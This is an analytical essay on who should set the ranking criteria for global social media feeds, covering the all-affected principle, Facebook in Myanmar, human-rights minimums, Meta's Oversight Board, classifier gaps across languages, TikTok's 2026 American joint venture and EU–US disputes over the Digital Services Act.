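Most of these laws exclude harms or regulate how people choose. Only the prominence rules and China's rules specify what a platform should favour.

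| Law or proposal | What it requires | Does it define a public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks | No. It lists harms, though some of them imply public goods such as media pluralism |
| KIDS Act proposal | Not rank children's feeds by engagement alone | No. It restricts a method |
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Explain the ranking and offer a feed without profiling | No. It leaves the choice to the user |
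| Australia's Act | Protect people from harm and offer a choice of feed | No, apart from safety |
| UK green paper | Make public broadcasters' news easier to find | In part, by choosing institutions |
| German media treaty | Make listed services easy to find on televisions | In part, through published criteria |
| China's 2022 rules | Promote mainstream values | Yes |

Excluding a harm leaves most of the ranking undecided. Suppose a regulator concludes that putting the angry post first is harmful and forbids it. Four of the six possible orders of the three posts remain legal, two with the flood warning first and two with the family photo first. If the government also chose among these four, it would be deciding what the feed is for, and it would face the objections about censorship and capture in full.

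A government could instead legislate about who chooses the criterion. A law could require the largest platforms to put the choice to a citizens' panel at regular intervals, publish the panel's reasons and follow its decision within limits that a court could review. The panel would then have the enforcement that Facebook's voters lacked, and ministers would have no say in which posts come first. None of the laws in the table requires such a panel.

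## Can one criterion serve users in many countries?

A law that lets a citizens' panel choose the criterion binds a platform only in the country that passes it. Facebook has about three billion users, who live under almost every government in the world, and one change to its ranking weights can reach all of them within days. Australians can elect a parliament to deal with that change, but it has no authority over feeds in Indonesia. No existing body represents all the people affected. The United Nations represents governments, including unelected ones, and doesn't regulate feeds.

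### A say for everyone affected

The family in the rumour example deserved a say because other people's feeds could get them hurt. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, wrote in 1970 that it was probably the best general principle available for deciding who should take part. It suits global platforms because it includes people regardless of which country they live in or whether they have an account.

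Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that almost any decision might affect almost anybody, so applying the principle consistently would give the whole world a vote on nearly everything. Frederick Whelan had earlier pointed out that the principle is circular. Who is affected depends on what the platform decides, so nobody can list the voters until after the vote.

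Equal votes may also be unfair when people have very different amounts at stake. Suppose a ranking rule matters slightly to 990 million users and could mean life or death for 10 million people in a country close to civil war. With one vote each, those 10 million people have 1% of the votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to stakes. If each of the 10 million has 200 times as much at stake as each of the other users, they get 2,000 million of 2,990 million votes, or 67%. But somebody has to decide how much each group has at stake, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its stakes.

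A worldwide panel chosen by lot is possible. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change picked 100 places in a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited one person near each. Small minorities would still rarely get a seat. About a million Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, lived in Myanmar before 2017, or roughly one in every 7,500 people worldwide. A random panel of 1,000 people would have had about a seven-in-eight chance of including none of them. The all-affected principle is therefore more useful for noticing who is missing from a decision than for counting votes.

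### The same rule for everyone

The best argument for one global criterion is equality. A person in a poor country with a weak regulator has as much right to protection from a rumour that incites violence as a person in France. A single rule is also easier for outsiders to audit, and it makes it harder for a government to demand a special version for its own citizens.

A single criterion is hard to apply across countries because people want different things from a feed, and the same feed can affect them differently. Stray and colleagues report that the importance of values such as tradition, civic engagement and environmental sustainability varies considerably between cultures, and they don't claim that their own list is universal. They also note that in the experiment that paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, those who left became slightly less polarised on political issues.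 When researchers tried to repeat this in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left social media for two weeks became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The effect depended on how ethnically mixed their offline friendships were, which suggests that social media had been giving some of them contact with other groups that they lacked offline.

The two studies measured different kinds of polarisation, so they don't contradict each other. But a company that had seen only the American result might have introduced a remedy in Bosnia that made matters worse.

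### A rule for each country

Countries already regulate broadcasting separately, and a national criterion could reflect local languages, laws and dangers. Where elections are free, voters could also change the criterion. Platforms can vary a feed by country. In October 2017 Facebook moved posts by publishers and other organisations from the main feed to a separate one in six countries, including Slovakia, Serbia and Cambodia. Publishers there lost much of their traffic overnight. A Serbian editor, Stevan Dojčinović, responded with an article headed "My Democracy Isn't Your Laboratory". Facebook ended the test the following March, saying that users were less satisfied with their feeds.

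Facebook made that decision without consulting any of the six countries. Letting their governments decide would have answered Dojčinović's complaint, but in some countries the government is the main danger.

Of the documented cases, Myanmar is the worst. Starting in August 2017, its army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh and committed mass killings and rapes. The army had used social media to spread hate speech and disinformation about the Rohingya, as Stray and colleagues note, partly through pages that appeared to be about celebrities and beauty. UN investigators reported in 2018 that "for most users, Facebook is the Internet". That November, Facebook agreed with a consultancy it had hired that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

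The ranking's contribution is harder to determine. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya. This is plausible, since ranking by engagement promotes posts that people react to strongly. But nobody ran an experiment at the time, and the army's pages had large followings of their own. The violence came before Facebook began ranking for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, so that change can't have caused it.

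Facebook adjusted its ranking for Myanmar alone. In June 2019 it said it had begun to demote everything shared by people there who repeatedly broke its rules. This was a sensible local variation, but it came nearly two years after the expulsions. A national criterion would hardly have helped the Rohingya in 2017, because the authorities who would have set it were defending the campaign against them.

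### Human rights as a shared minimum

One compromise is to apply the same minimum standard everywhere and let countries or communities decide what to add to it. International human rights law is the usual proposal for the minimum because most governments have already accepted it.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

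- a law provides for it, in terms clear enough for people to follow;
- it serves one of the listed aims, which are other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health and public morals;
- it is necessary for that aim and goes no further than it has to.

Article 20 requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence on national, racial or religious grounds.

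The treaty binds states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN's Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do cover companies, but they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly. Under them, companies should find out how their business may harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, report on what they have done and help to provide a remedy. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can put them right. By that standard, Myanmar should have come before many richer markets.

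UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, applied these ideas to platforms in guidelines published in November 2023, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries. Under the guidelines, platforms should respect human rights when they select and order posts as well as when they remove them. Platforms should also assess risks before major changes, elections and conflicts, explain their systems, and work in the languages their users speak. Governments should leave enforcement to independent regulators. The guidelines are voluntary, and free-expression groups warned during the drafting that authoritarian governments could use them to justify controlling platforms.

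### What rights leave open

A rights-based minimum would rule out some rankings, such as one that promotes calls to kill the Rohingya or hides posts because Rohingya people wrote them. It would leave the order of everything else mostly undecided, as does a law that only excludes a harm. Stray and colleagues make the same point about news, where a rule against promoting false information doesn't help decide which true information to select.

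The three tests in Article 19 also depend on a baseline of no restriction. When a state bans a newspaper, a judge can compare the ban with no ban. A feed has no such baseline, because moving one post up moves another down. If every loss of position counted as a restriction, a platform would have to justify the place of every post, but if none did, it could make a whole minority almost invisible without restricting anyone. Nobody has a human right to be ranked first, but the law is useful for extreme cases and for demotions that single out a person or a subject.

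Meta's Oversight Board has met this limit. It judges cases largely by the tests in Article 19. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice doesn't, and users can appeal to it only about particular posts or accounts. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook how the News Feed had affected the visibility of his posts. Facebook declined to answer. The Board then recommended a full review of how the platform's design might have contributed to the violence at the US Capitol, and Facebook cited the election studies it was already running with academics. Alan Rusbridger, a member of the Board, told British legislators that year that the Board would surely ask to see the algorithm at some point, though he wasn't certain that members would understand it.

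The Board has ruled on ranking when a case about a post raised it. In December 2023 it considered two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, one showing the aftermath of a strike at a Gaza hospital and the other a hostage being taken. Meta had restored both behind warning screens but stopped its algorithms from recommending them. The Board found this exclusion disproportionate, given the public interest in evidence of possible atrocities. It can therefore object when Meta excludes a post from recommendations, but it has no case in which to consider whether such videos should rank above or below family photos.

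### Leaving it to communities

A separate criterion for each country would suit many users poorly. A Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh may have more in common online with relatives in Malaysia than with anyone nearby. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a platform, a community or a single user could set the weights in their value-based ranking. Its 19 values come from research in many cultures, which found that people everywhere recognise them but give them different priorities. That suggests using one list of values everywhere and letting the weights vary locally. However, Jahanbakhsh's team ran their experiments with Americans, and they warn that language models tend to be biased towards Western values.

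Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, already lets each server set its own rules on curation and moderation. This answers the complaint that distant managers in California impose one taste on everyone.

Letting each community set its own criterion doesn't protect outsiders. In 2019 Gab, a site popular with the American far right, switched to Mastodon's software, and most other servers blocked it. The block kept Gab's posts out of their members' feeds, but it couldn't stop people on Gab from inciting each other against outsiders. A community can also treat its own dissenters badly, and people who belong to several communities, or to none, need somebody to choose their default criterion.

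A shared minimum with local choice above it therefore seems better than any of the other three arrangements alone. It would apply the same rights everywhere, put the most effort where harm could be most severe, and leave the balance between news, friends and entertainment to be decided locally. But it would need tools that work where the danger is greatest.

### Unfamiliar divides and languages

Researchers developed most of those tools in the United States, and the main experiments on real feeds tested whether Democrats and Republicans became less hostile to each other. In many countries, politics doesn't divide into two main camps. If a platform requires every group to approve of a post, that requirement gets harder to meet as the number of groups grows. For example, if each group independently has a 60% chance of approving, the chance that all approve is 36% with two groups but under 5%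 with six.

A platform could instead consider only the largest divide. In Myanmar in 2017, that might have meant looking for agreement between supporters of the army and supporters of Aung San Suu Kyi's elected party. Many people on both sides approved of the campaign against the Rohingya, so bridging could have ranked posts expressing hatred of the Rohingya higher.

Language causes a more basic problem. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in 2015 could speak Burmese. Facebook's automatic translation turned one Burmese call to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Most phones in Myanmar also encoded text with Zawgyi, a local system that international software often misread, so a classifier could fail on a post because it couldn't decode the text.

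Current language models are much better at Burmese than earlier ones were. But accuracy still tends to be lower in languages with less text to learn from, so the same rule can have different effects in different languages. Suppose a platform demotes hostile posts everywhere, and its classifier finds 80% of them in English and 30% in another language. Of every 100 hostile posts in each language, 20 would escape demotion in English and 70 in the other language.

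Companies have tended to spend most where regulators and journalists watch them most closely. Leaked documents showed that in 2020 Facebook allocated to the United States 87% of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation, although only about a tenth of its daily users lived in North America. Facebook said the figures were incomplete. Outside research has a similar bias. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok targets advertising at minors, describes research on algorithms as concentrated on a few platforms, Western countries and English. Platforms therefore have the least reason to expect outside researchers to find problems in the places where their tools are worst.

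### Posts that cross borders

A post that people see in two countries falls under the rules of both, which leads to direct conflict over removals. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator ordered X to hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked them in Australia, but the regulator wanted them hidden worldwide. A federal judge refused to extend the order, partly because other countries would probably ignore it.

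Ranking is easier to divide, since a platform can put the same post first in one country and fiftieth in another. The person who makes the post, however, makes only one version. Suppose a commentator gets 90% of her views in a large country that ranks by engagement and 10% in a small one that demotes hostility. An insult raises her views by 20% in the large country and halves them in the small one. Her total becomes

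0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.13

times what it was, so the insult still pays. The small country can keep some of her insults out of its feeds, but it has little influence over what she says.

### An American TikTok

The United States has gone furthest in separating its users' feeds from everyone else's. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, gave up control of the American business. One reason was the fear that China's government could use the algorithm to influence what Americans see. The law also required an end to any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on the algorithm.

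In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American app. According to Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, three managing investors hold 15% each: Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the law's limit of 20%. The venture decides what to remove from the American app. It has also promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and to keep the algorithm on Oracle's servers. TikTok's global business still runs the app's advertising and online shopping, and Americans can still see videos from abroad.

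ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture. Fortune (2026) reports that ByteDance will continue to earn meaningful revenue from the venture, and that the arrangement closely resembles one ByteDance proposed years ago. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* criticises that earlier plan, arguing that moving data to American servers changes where it is stored but not who controls the system that uses it.

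Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the 2024 law, raised similar doubts in a letter to the venture in May. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a copy of the code once or would keep monitoring and overseeing it, and whether the retraining covered the whole ranking system or only parts. The venture also reviews the source code for signs of manipulation, but TikTok's software has an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle once thought a review would take three years. ByteDance could also present a harmful change as an urgent security fix, and the venture would then have to choose between checking it properly and installing it quickly to protect users.

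In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that ByteDance no longer develops or controls the American app. The opinion's summary describes the algorithm as already revised, but the opinion relies on a letter from the venture that describes the retraining as still going on. In August, Vought (2026) lifted the ban on TikTok on federal employees' devices in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

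Investors in rival companies sued over the deal in March, and a whistleblower then approached their lawyers about joining the case. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that ByteDance can still push propaganda at American users and take their data, but no court has established this. TikTok's representatives are due to answer questions about Chinese influence on the algorithm before a House of Representatives committee on 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the news site of that name. The American venture's head of security was due at a similar session in August, but the company withdrew.

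None of these documents says what the American feed should favour. Retraining changes the model's predictions because Americans watch and share different videos from people elsewhere. A cricket clip will probably score lower than before and a baseball clip higher. But the feed still ranks by engagement unless somebody also changes the weights. Congress decided which country's companies may control the algorithm and let those companies choose the criterion.

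### European rules and American objections

The European Union has tried to regulate platforms without changing who owns them. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. Companies often find it cheaper to apply one strict standard everywhere than to run two versions, and other governments copy the EU's laws.

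The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has had some influence on lawmakers elsewhere. A 2023 Brazilian bill borrowed its idea of assessing systemic risks, though the bill stalled after strong opposition from platforms. Platforms have less reason to apply the DSA's ranking rules worldwide, because they can easily run a separate version of a feed for Europe. When the DSA's duties began in August 2023, Meta and TikTok let Europeans turn off personalised ranking in parts of their apps but didn't offer Americans the same choice.

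American officials nevertheless treat the DSA as a threat to speech at home. In August 2025 the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might break that law. In December the EU fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. None of the three breaches concerned ranking, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four European campaigners. The US ambassador's criticism of Australia's law in 2026 is part of the same dispute.

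The objection has some force against rules on removal. Platforms usually write one set of content rules for the whole world, so pressure from the EU can change what Americans may post to other Americans. The objection is weaker against rules on ranking, because a platform can apply those to European feeds alone. American companies' decisions also affect other countries. When Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a ranking goal in 2018, managers in California changed the incentives of political parties in Poland, Spain and India, whose voters had no say in the decision.

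Congress thought foreign control of a feed was dangerous enough to justify breaking up a company. Other governments could make the same argument about Facebook and YouTube and demand national versions. The EU might have the money and expertise to supervise one, but many smaller countries would not. Myanmar's generals, who seized full power in 2021, would have the same claim to a national version as any other government.
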